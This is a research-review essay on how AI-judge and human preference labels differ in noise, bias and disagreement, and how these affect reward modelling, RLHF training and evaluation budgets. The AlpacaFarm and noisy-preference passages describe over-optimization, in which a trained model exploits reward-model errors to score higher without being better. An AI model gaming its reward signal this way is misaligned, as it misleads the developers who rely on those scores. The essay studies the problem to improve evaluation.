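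Using different judges helps more, because some of their biases cancel. The gain depends on the correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.39, as Kohli found for nine models on a different task, the floor would be about 0.39 × 0.80 = 0.31, and even a very large panel would be only about as accurate as five people.

The comparison changes when the target is one person's judgment. If the judge's pattern is unrelated to Ruth's, one AI label misses her settled view by 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.45, while one label from Ruth misses it by 0.85.

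### When one AI estimate matched several people

Amin and colleagues tested the formula's main prediction on 120 online comments. On average, over 50 women, over 50 men and about 15 non-binary people had said how toxic they personally found each comment. The share of a group that found a comment toxic served as the right answer for that group. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as close to the women's answer as the average of three to five women's labels.

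The average of three to five labels is a fairly weak benchmark on comments that divide people. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.24, and an average of three to five typically misses the true share by 22 to 28 percentage points. The models also had the advantage of giving a percentage rather than a yes-or-no label. But the format doesn't explain the whole result, because people who estimated the same percentages did worse than the models. These people tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, and women had particular trouble predicting men's judgments.

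The models in this study predicted a group's view rather than giving their own. An AI judge asked "Which response is better?" has a different task, so the result does not show that its answer is worth three to five people's labels. If the target is a population's average judgment, the evaluator should ask the judge to predict that average.

Even then, a model can go from predicting people's ratings to judging the comment itself. Given a comment that called all men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned step by step that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic. The true figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues found the same shift from predicting to applying a rule in the other reasoning traces they read. The shift made estimates worse for models that already guessed too low, but better for some that guessed too high.

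The models' advantage also shrank for some narrower groups. On the safety ratings in DICES-350, all 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models predicted the views of young men with little education better than those of young people in general. Errors were generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as white raters.

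A model can do well on such tests by estimating how offensive a comment is overall, even if it can't estimate how groups differ. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimated gap between two groups' views correlated with the real gap across comments. For men and women, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when members of each group estimated their own group's view, but 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the reasoning models.

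The models' low variance came partly from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely, but this stage also added bias. Amin and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. In Gemma 3 12B, it cut the variance of repeated estimates about 33-fold and raised the average bias from 0.9 to 9.8 percentage points. In Ministral 3 14B, the variance fell 16-fold and the bias rose from 1.7 to 9.2 points. With one estimate per comment, the post-trained models were still more accurate. Averaging many estimates would reduce that advantage, though the bias figures may understate how biased the models were before post-training, because overestimates on some comments cancel underestimates on others.

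### Training on steadier labels

The single GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues used as a judge in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) had a variability of 0.10, compared with 0.35 for people. Since the prompt ran at temperature zero, much of this variability probably came from shuffling the order of the responses, or from the other pairs that GPT-4 labelled in the same batch.

The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and then optimized a small language model, LLaMA 7B, against them. With human labels, LLaMA's win rate rose and then fell, even as its reward scores kept climbing. This is over-optimization, which happens because a reward model only approximates what raters want, and enough optimization pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates. When the steady GPT-4 prompt both supplied the labels and graded the results, the win rate did not fall.

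That doesn't prove steady labels prevent over-optimization by human standards. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a model that learns to write them will keep getting higher scores from GPT-4, whatever people think of its answers. In the all-GPT-4 experiment, choosing the best of 1,024 responses also ranked well above reinforcement learning, while people ranked reinforcement learning higher. Dubois and colleagues warned that a developer who relied on that experiment would keep optimizing for too long.

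They also tested which kind of variability causes over-optimization. They used either the single GPT-4 prompt or the 13 judges from their simulator, and in each case either left the labels alone or flipped a quarter of them at random. With both sources of labels, the win rate eventually fell when labels were flipped and otherwise kept rising. Flipping only 17.5% of the labels did not make it fall. Without flips, the 13 judges had a variability of 0.26, closer to the human figure than to the single prompt's, but they caused no over-optimization. Random inconsistency was therefore much more harmful than lasting differences between judges. However, the 13 judges were all OpenAI models and probably disagreed less deeply than people with opposing values would.

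Reidsma and Carletta found that machine learning tolerates random noise, but they were concerned with how well a model learns from labels. Here a second model then exploits the first one's errors, which explains the apparent conflict. More labels can also compensate for random noise. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns an 80/20 split into 65/35, which halves the signal, so learning the preference equally well takes about four times as many labels.

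People then judged the finished models against a fixed reference model:

| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 AI judges, a quarter of labels flipped | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The noisy simulated labels brought no benefit, while the steady prompt gained six points over the starting model. Dubois and colleagues concluded that a developer who wants to deploy a model trained on AI labels should use one consistent judge, even though the noisier pool imitates people better. Human labels still did best, though they were much more variable than GPT-4's. With 805 test instructions, the margin of error on the difference between two win rates is about five points, so the gap between 50% and 55% is less certain than the gap between 43% and 50%. The grading may also have favored the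 human-label model, because crowdworkers both supplied its labels and graded it. Its training used a penalty ten times as strong as the one in the simulated runs, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Later work treats noise as varying from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorize wrong labels, and language models that then exploit the resulting errors. It estimates that noise affects 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 25% for HH-RLHF. These estimates probably include more than mistakes, since a dataset with 47.8% of its labels wrong would be barely more accurate than coin tosses. HH-RLHF combines labels for helpfulness with labels for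 harmlessness, so an estimator that assumes a single standard may count conflicts between the two as noise.

*CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to correct the rest. It notes that people label consistently when one response breaks an explicit instruction, but less consistently when they choose between practical help and empathy, where both responses can be reasonable. Ruth and Omar disagree about this kind of choice, but *CleanRM* assumes that each pair has one true preference, so the method could remove their disagreement as if it were an error. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response distorts such cases less. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded labels were less confident when preferences were subtle and made far fewer confident mistakes.

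### How training enlarges a lopsided label

A steady judge also affects how far training moves a model. Suppose people split 60/40 in favor of blunt responses to questions like the man's about his chest, while an AI judge picks the blunt one 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the two responses is the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(60/40) = 0.41 with the human labels and ln(95/5) = 2.94 with the AI labels.

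Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(reward gap/λ), the rule that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to stressed raters and that follows from the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). As before, λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.5 and the original model produces the two responses equally often, training has these effects:

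| Labels favoring the blunt response | Reward gap | Multiplier on the odds | Blunt responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 361 | 99.7% |

The reward model does not record whether the judge removed people's slips or overruled 40% of the people. In either case, training makes the gentle response almost disappear.

Human labels offer only limited protection. With λ at 0.1, a model trained on the 60/40 split would also give the blunt response 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, where a model trained without any penalty would always give the response that 51% of people prefer, even if its reward model described everyone's preferences perfectly. The penalty also preserves some of the original model's tendencies. If that model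 gives the gentle response four times as often as the blunt one, training on the 60/40 labels with λ at 0.5 raises the blunt response only to 36%.

These figures show where training would end up if it continued, but developers usually stop earlier. In *AlpacaFarm*, performance peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps. Reward models also learn from many similar pairs rather than from a hundred labels on one pair, so the relevant split is across a whole type of question. Direct preference optimization, one of the methods that skip the reward model, adjusts the language model directly to fit the recorded choices. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' observation that a model trained this way can drift toward giving one answer every time, because the method loses the restraint that a separate reward model provides.

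Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the trained model gives each response as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In tests on two small models, the penalty reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. They did not test whether people with minority preferences liked the results better.

Matching the split isn't always a good aim. If a chatbot knows nothing about its users, always giving the blunt response pleases 60% of them. Giving it 60% of the time pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Matching makes more sense when the user wants to know what other people think. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80.

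### Pooling people who want different things

Collecting labels from many people does not guarantee that training will serve them well on average. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. They prove that a standard reward model then ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response is chosen over the others.

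Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 1 point for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 points. But 80% of the labels favor leaving the information out, so training removes it.

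Pooling is harmless if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, because the reward model then ranks responses in the same order as their average utility. Ordinary mistakes may come close to meeting these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because one group cares far more than everyone else about one particular response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a reward model's tendency to give less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, since a policy that follows whoever cares most could be dangerous.

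The majority can also lose. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Nearly everyone likes the first best and mildly prefers the second to the third, while a tiny minority loves the third. Almost all the comparisons involve the first response. The second loses nearly all of these, but the third wins slightly more often because of that minority, so the reward model ranks it above the second. If the original model hardly ever produces the first response, training then favors the third, although the second is far better for people on average. An alternative called Nash learning avoids this failure by looking for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in direct comparisons.

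This theory treats inconsistency as a sign of weak preference, so random choices are useful. Gölz and colleagues derive a guarantee for one comparison per person, measured as a share of the best average utility. The guarantee is 92% when people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 only 73% of the time. It falls below 40% when they do so about 99% of the time, and to 20% or less when they practically never choose the worse option. Removing inconsistency from people's labels could therefore destroy useful information, but only if the inconsistency reflects weak preferences rather than accidental errors such as misclicks.

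A single steady AI judge formally removes the pooling problem, because all the labels come from one set of preferences. The reward model can then learn those preferences accurately. Any difference between them and the average preferences of the people the chatbot serves is the bias in the error formula.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied HH-RLHF, a real dataset with hidden context. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When the researchers instead predicted a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the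 low end of the range, the figure fell to 13%, with only a small loss in accuracy on helpfulness. Pooling conflicting standards can therefore do measurable harm. But the conflict here came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often differences in people's values cause the same harm.

### The cost to minorities

The most direct evidence that a shared policy can hurt minorities comes from a study of coffee ratings. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to measure how much each person valued each coffee. They simulated one choice per person, always for the coffee that person rated higher, and used only those choices to learn which mix of coffees to serve. They then used the ratings to determine how satisfied people would have been with that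 mix.

Serving everyone the mix that Nash learning chose raised average satisfaction compared with serving the four coffees equally often, but it lowered satisfaction in several groups. For the worst-served group, the best possible mix would have been worth 28% more than the one it got. With no learning, the shortfall was 12%. A method that adapted the mix to each person's age, coffee expertise and other characteristics reduced it to 8%.

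When some responses are plainly bad, learning one policy from what most people prefer can benefit nearly everyone, including the worst-served group. Brodkey and colleagues repeated the experiment with six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated while playing 16 personas. The shortfall for the worst-served group was 74% with no learning, 36% with one policy and 7% with a policy that adapted to the group. The single policy helped this group partly because two of the six answers were wrong and learning avoided them.

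The coffee study used real ratings but simulated choices, and the researchers picked the groups partly by looking at some of the data. It also compared one policy with several, not human labels with AI labels. The *AlpacaFarm* experiment did compare the two kinds of labels but reported only overall win rates, so a gain for most people could have hidden a loss for some. A direct test would train one model on varied human labels and another on a consistent judge's labels, then ask people with known minority views to rate both.

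Finished models do seem to neglect such views. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, in which language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. Preference collapse would produce this pattern, but so could the models' original training data.

A steady error could also spread. Amin and colleagues warn that a judge that settles on a wrong estimate of a group's view could reinforce a monoculture, and they recommend regular checks by people. The risk grows if models trained on a judge's labels then label data for later models. A random mistake by one human rater is unlikely to survive that process, but an error that every generation of judges repeats could grow each time. This is still a prediction, and testing it would require tracking the same error through several generations of models.

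## Choosing who labels, and what to report

A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to decide how many labels to buy from people, how many from AI judges, and for which items. Before buying any, they should write down what the labels are meant to estimate and whose judgments count. A small pilot can then guide most of the remaining choices.

### Reading the pilot

A reasonable pilot is a smaller version of the crossed study proposed earlier. Twenty people from the chosen population label the same 50 randomly chosen pairs twice, at least a week apart. Five AI judges from different companies label each pair eight times, with the wording and response order varied as before. At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the human labels cost $2,000 and the AI labels cost $20.

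*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed defaults for the AI part. For a single-choice label, it suggests three to five wordings, 20 calls per wording and two models. Most of that money goes to repeated calls. These hardly affected Messing's benchmark average but mattered a good deal for some of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested, so a pilot is a better guide than a default.

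| Pilot result | If the target is the average judgment | If the target is the spread or each person's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly within-rater noise | Use an AI judge if it tracks the human consensus, otherwise add people | Ask the same people again |
| Large stable disagreement | Have many different people label each item | Keep every person's labels separate |
| Large severity differences | Rotate the raters or adjust their scores | Adjust only for habits of using the scale |
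| AI judges disagree among themselves | Check the instructions, then send the items to people | Do the same, and don't treat the judges' split as people's split |

A consistent AI judge erases little lasting disagreement when most of the variation between raters is noise, but large stable disagreement is a reason to keep human raters. Camuffo and colleagues advise against any AI labelling where experts disagree for substantive reasons. This is stricter than needed for an evaluator who only wants the average and can check the judge against it, but sound for the other two targets.

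Disagreement among AI judges can be extreme. Camuffo and colleagues had six models compare the same two business plans repeatedly. One model chose plan A every time, four chose it in 75% to 85% of calls, and one chose plan B in 85%. Camuffo and colleagues treat such persistent disagreement as a reason to revisit the rubric. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI agents handle private information, showed its judges people's labels for responses to the same prompt, and every pair of judges then agreed more often. But judges shown the same labels are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

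Adding new model families to a panel helps more than adding new prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

### Rotating judges across items

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's average score and has five AI judges of different severity. Having one judge score every response puts that judge's full severity into the average, while having all five score every response takes five times as many judgments. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns the judges in rotation instead. The developer shuffles the prompts, then gives the first response to the first judge, the second to the second judge and so on, starting again after the fifth. Each judge scores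 the same number of responses, so the judges' departures from the panel's average severity cancel.

If the developer instead picks a judge at random each time, some judges will score more responses than others. With B responses to each of n prompts and one judge per response, the variance of the average, apart from differences between prompts, is:

Random judge: [σ²(g) + σ²(r) + σ²(e)]/(nB)

Rotation: [σ²(g) + σ²(e)]/(nB)

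Here σ²(g) is the variance between the chatbot's own responses to the same prompt, σ²(r) is the variance in judge severity, and σ²(e) is the remaining variance. For Gemini 3 Flash on the benchmark MT-Bench, the estimates were about 0, 0.435 and 0.661, so rotation reduces the numerator by 40%, from 1.096 to 0.661. For the other four chatbots tested, the reduction was between 27% and 35%.

These five chatbots also served as the judges. Depending on which one judged, three different chatbots came top. Qwen 2.5 came last according to the whole panel but tied for first when it judged itself. Zhu and colleagues then drew repeated samples with five judge calls per prompt and counted how often the winner differed from the full panel's winner:

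| Assignment of judges | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | 33% |
| All five judges on one response | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

On a benchmark of mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples. Every method that used several judges picked the right winner every time, so rotation had no advantage there.

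Rotation cancels only the judges' average severity. It does not remove a judge's odd reactions to particular items or any bias that the whole panel shares. The method also assumes that all judges cost the same. It is most useful for benchmark scores, since severity mostly cancels out in the choices used to train a reward model.

### Adjusting for each rater's use of the scale

An evaluator can also correct scores after collecting them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first gives each response a shared score. Raj then fits a straight line for each rater:

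predicted rating = α × shared score + β

The slope α measures how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale, and β is the rater's baseline. A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulls each rater's α and β toward the average rater's. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that estimate.

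Suppose raters' baselines have a variance of 100, and single ratings scatter around a rater's line with a variance of 500. After five ratings, V is 500/5 = 100 and the weight is one half. A rater who looks 20 points harsher than average is then treated as 10 points harsher. After 45 ratings the weight is 0.9 and the correction is 18 points.

For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3 points (8.6%). In PluriHarms it fell by 9.7%. The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than the single line. Raj also gives a formula that uses a pilot's variance components to forecast the gain. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four rating datasets, but on MultiPref's graded preferences it predicted a gain of 18% when the real gain was 0.5%.

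The adjustment can't change which of two responses the model expects a rater to prefer, because a rising line keeps the scores in the same order. The adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raters with truly unusual standards are especially at risk, since the method pulls them toward the average, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters. The results also depend on the reward model. In a related test on coherence scores, errors more than doubled with two of four base models.

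### Separating group differences from careless labels

Large stable disagreement sometimes follows a division that the evaluator can observe, such as age or profession. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses these groups to distinguish dissent from carelessness without repeated labels. Its statistical model assumes that each group has one true label for each item. Attentive annotators give their group's label, while careless ones choose by habit, such as always picking the first option. Fitting the model estimates the group labels and rates of carelessness that together best explain the data. If Omar disagrees with the majority but the rest of his group does too, the model treats his label as the group's view. If he often disagrees with his own group, the model gives his labels less weight.

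In simulations with 150 annotators, NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one right answer for everyone. When a minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. A minority of 10% needed more than 15 labels per item, so researchers need to recruit small groups deliberately.

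On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw labels. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think opinions in the offensiveness data did not divide along demographic lines.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes each group has one view. If Ruth and Omar belong to the same group, NUTMEG has to treat one of them as careless. Having both of them label a few items again would help correct this.

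### Recording the split

A label can also record that 60% of people prefer the blunt response, instead of naming a winner. The most direct way to get such a label is to collect judgments from several people and keep them all. A cheaper way is to ask a model what share of people would choose each response. Ni and colleagues found this far more accurate than having the model judge the item repeatedly and counting its answers. Amin and colleagues cite a similar result, in which models described a range of opinion better than they reproduced it through role-play.

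Models' estimates of human disagreement are still rough. For HelpSteer2 preferences, Ni and colleagues compared the disagreement models predicted on each item with the disagreement among people. The average correlation was between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on the type of model, and the best was 0.23.

They also fine-tuned two small models on thousands of human labels. On the most divided items, these missed the real split by 9 and 11 percentage points, compared with 18 for the best language model. This is weak evidence for buying human labels, because every one of those items had a minority of between a third and a half. A model that always answered 50% would be only 10 points off when five people split three to two. On a random sample of items, the small models' predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the real disagreement (0.003 and 0.020). An evaluator should therefore test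 predicted splits on all kinds of items, including those on which people agree.

### Personas

Giving a panel of AI judges demographic personas, such as a Black woman with a graduate degree, is not a reliable way to restore the differences between raters that a single judge lacks. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested personas with 23 open-weight models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a persona, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. Personas moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where personas that combined two attributes made it worse.

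Of four women who rated one comment in the data, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, which reflected the most common rating but understated the women's disagreement.

A newer model had similar problems. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used GPT-5.2 with personas to estimate how offensive people of different ages found Reddit comments. For people aged 35 to 49, none of the confidence intervals from 20 trials contained the group's real average. Evaluators therefore need to check personas against labels from the groups they imitate, and an evaluator with enough of those labels may not need the personas.

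### Why added randomness doesn't restore disagreement

Raising an AI judge's temperature or flipping some of its labels at random is an even easier way to increase variance, but the added variance does not persist when the judge labels again. In the running example, adding random noise with a variance of 1.35 to the judge's 0.10 would match the variance of 1.45 found among people, of which 0.65 persists when they label again.

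Random flips also add disagreement to items on which people agree. Suppose a judge always picks the blunt response to the man with chest tightness, and the developer flips 40% of its labels at random. This gives the same 60/40 split as in the two towns. It also gives a 60/40 split on a pair where nobody would choose one of the responses because it recommends a lethal dose. Flips on different pairs are also unrelated, whereas people who choose candour on one pair tend to choose it on others.

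A higher temperature is slightly better, because it adds more variation where the model gives several answers similar probabilities. But a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer to a question that divides people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at temperature 1 gave the same answer every time in some conditions where people's answers varied. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), raising the temperature to 2 in a word-association task brought one model's score for variety up to 33.8, close to the human score of 38.4, but made its associations less typical of people's.

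*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) is more favourable to this approach. In a business experiment, higher temperatures brought the distribution of a model's answers closer to that of people's answers. This may be enough for an evaluator who only needs the overall distribution for one question, but it doesn't give separate runs of the model the lasting differences that exist between people.

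### Sending divided items to people

Mehrotra and colleagues focus a small number of human labels on the groups that an AI model represents worst. The model labels everything first, then the researchers collect some human labels at random to learn which groups' ratings the model tends to get wrong. They sample more labels from those groups and update the predictions after each batch. They then use the gaps between human and AI labels to correct the AI's average for each group. They weight each gap by the inverse of the human label's chance of being selected, so a gap from a label with a one-in-five chance counts five times.

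For offensiveness, the corrected intervals contained the true group average 95% of the time, compared with 12% to 53% for GPT-5.2 without human labels. Targeting contributed very little to that improvement, most of which came from the correction. Among people over 50, the hardest group, the error was 5.2 percentage points with targeting and 5.6 with random sampling. Averaged over all age groups, targeting raised the error from 3.9 to 6.0 points. Random sampling is therefore the better choice unless the evaluator cares most about the worst-represented group.

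Choosing items instead of groups requires a way to flag the items that divide people. One signal that is easy to collect is how much a model's labels change when the prompt is reworded. Nakamura and colleagues gave models 64 versions of each prompt and found that the labels generally varied more on texts that divided people, though not for one small Mistral model. Any such flag will miss some items. *ACT as Human* (2025), which sends likely AI errors to people, recommends having people check a share of items equal to the AI's measured error rate, plus a buffer. Having people check a further 10% nearly closed the remaining performance gap on four of six datasets.

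Labellers also have to give their own views. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) examines paid labellers who rely on AI assistance. It proposes mixing in tasks where the assistant deliberately gives a wrong label, and paying a bonus to labellers who catch it. This works for questions of fact but not for questions of taste, which have no wrong label.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants the average judgment on 1,000 pairs and has $2,000 left after the pilot. Ten of the pilot's 50 pairs (20%) were stably divided, and nearly all of those set candour against comfort. The developer uses that feature and the disagreement among AI judges to flag 200 of the 1,000 pairs.

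The average stable disagreement of 0.60 in the invented study could come from values of 2.20 on divided pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Suppose the AI judge's squared bias, which averages 0.70, is 1.50 on divided pairs and 0.50 on the rest. If the other components stay the same, the average of k people has an expected squared error of (2.20 + 0.75)/k + 0.05 on a divided pair and (0.20 + 0.75)/k + 0.05 on any other. One AI call has an expected squared error of 1.60 on a divided pair and 0.60 on any other.

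The mixed plan includes one AI label for every pair ($10), eight human labels for each flagged pair ($1,600), and three human labels for each of 130 randomly chosen unflagged pairs ($390). If a pair has human labels, their average replaces the AI label.

| Plan | Cost | Error on the 200 divided pairs | Error on the other 800 | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI label per pair | $10 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
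| Two people per pair | $2,000 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Mixed plan | $2,000 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Two people per pair are only slightly more accurate than one AI call, at 200 times the cost. The mixed plan does better by concentrating the human labels. Even if the flag picked the 200 pairs no better than chance, the overall error would be about 0.64, and a perfect flag would lower it to 0.53. The 130 random pairs also help estimate how many divided pairs the flag missed.

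The plan depends on the invented figures and on what the developer wants to measure. After a pilot of 50 pairs, the true share of divided pairs could still be anywhere between about 11% and 33%. Eight people per pair are also too few to measure the split on any one pair, since the standard error for a 60/40 split would be 17 percentage points. A developer who wants to measure the split could have 32 people label each of 50 divided pairs for the same $1,600, which would reduce the standard error to about 9 points.

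A human label may also cost less than $1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimated its annotation cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At $0.10, the developer could have 20 people label every pair. The error would then be 0.12, and the developer would hardly need an AI judge.

The pilot cost about as much as the labelling. For a single batch of 1,000 pairs, a developer who only wants the average is better off skipping it and having four people label each pair, which gives an error of 0.39. In this example, the pilot pays for itself by the third batch of similar pairs. A developer who needs to know how much of the disagreement lasts has to run the pilot even for a single batch.

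### What to report

A report on human or AI preference labels should state:

- **Target:** whether the labels estimate the average judgment, the spread or each person's own judgment.
- **Population:** whom the raters are meant to represent, how many there were and how the evaluator recruited them.
- **Repeats:** how many raters labelled items again, how long afterwards, and whether they could choose "no preference". For AI judges, this includes the number of wordings, response orders and calls.
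- **Variance components:** separate estimates for people and AI judges on the same items, with intervals.
- **Judge versions:** the exact models, dates, prompts and temperature.
- **Divided items:** results for these separately from the rest.

Separate results matter because an overall figure can hide weaker performance on some items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an AI judge making yes-or-no judgments matched people's most common label 80% of the time when three or four of five people agreed, but 76% when only two did. Xu and colleagues also want developers to release each annotator's labels. They suggest measuring "minority regret", how much worse a model serves a minority than a model built for that group would.

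Several signs suggest that a comparison between people and AI judges has gone wrong:

- It compares many people with many calls to one AI judge and treats both as samples of opinion.
- It counts votes from different AI judges as independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.
- The AI judge's repeated labels are identical because of stored answers or a temperature of zero, and the report calls this reliability.
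- People and AI judges worked from different instructions, or only one of them could declare a tie.
- The only evidence of accuracy is agreement with the majority.
- The conclusion changes when the analyst leaves out one rater or one judge.
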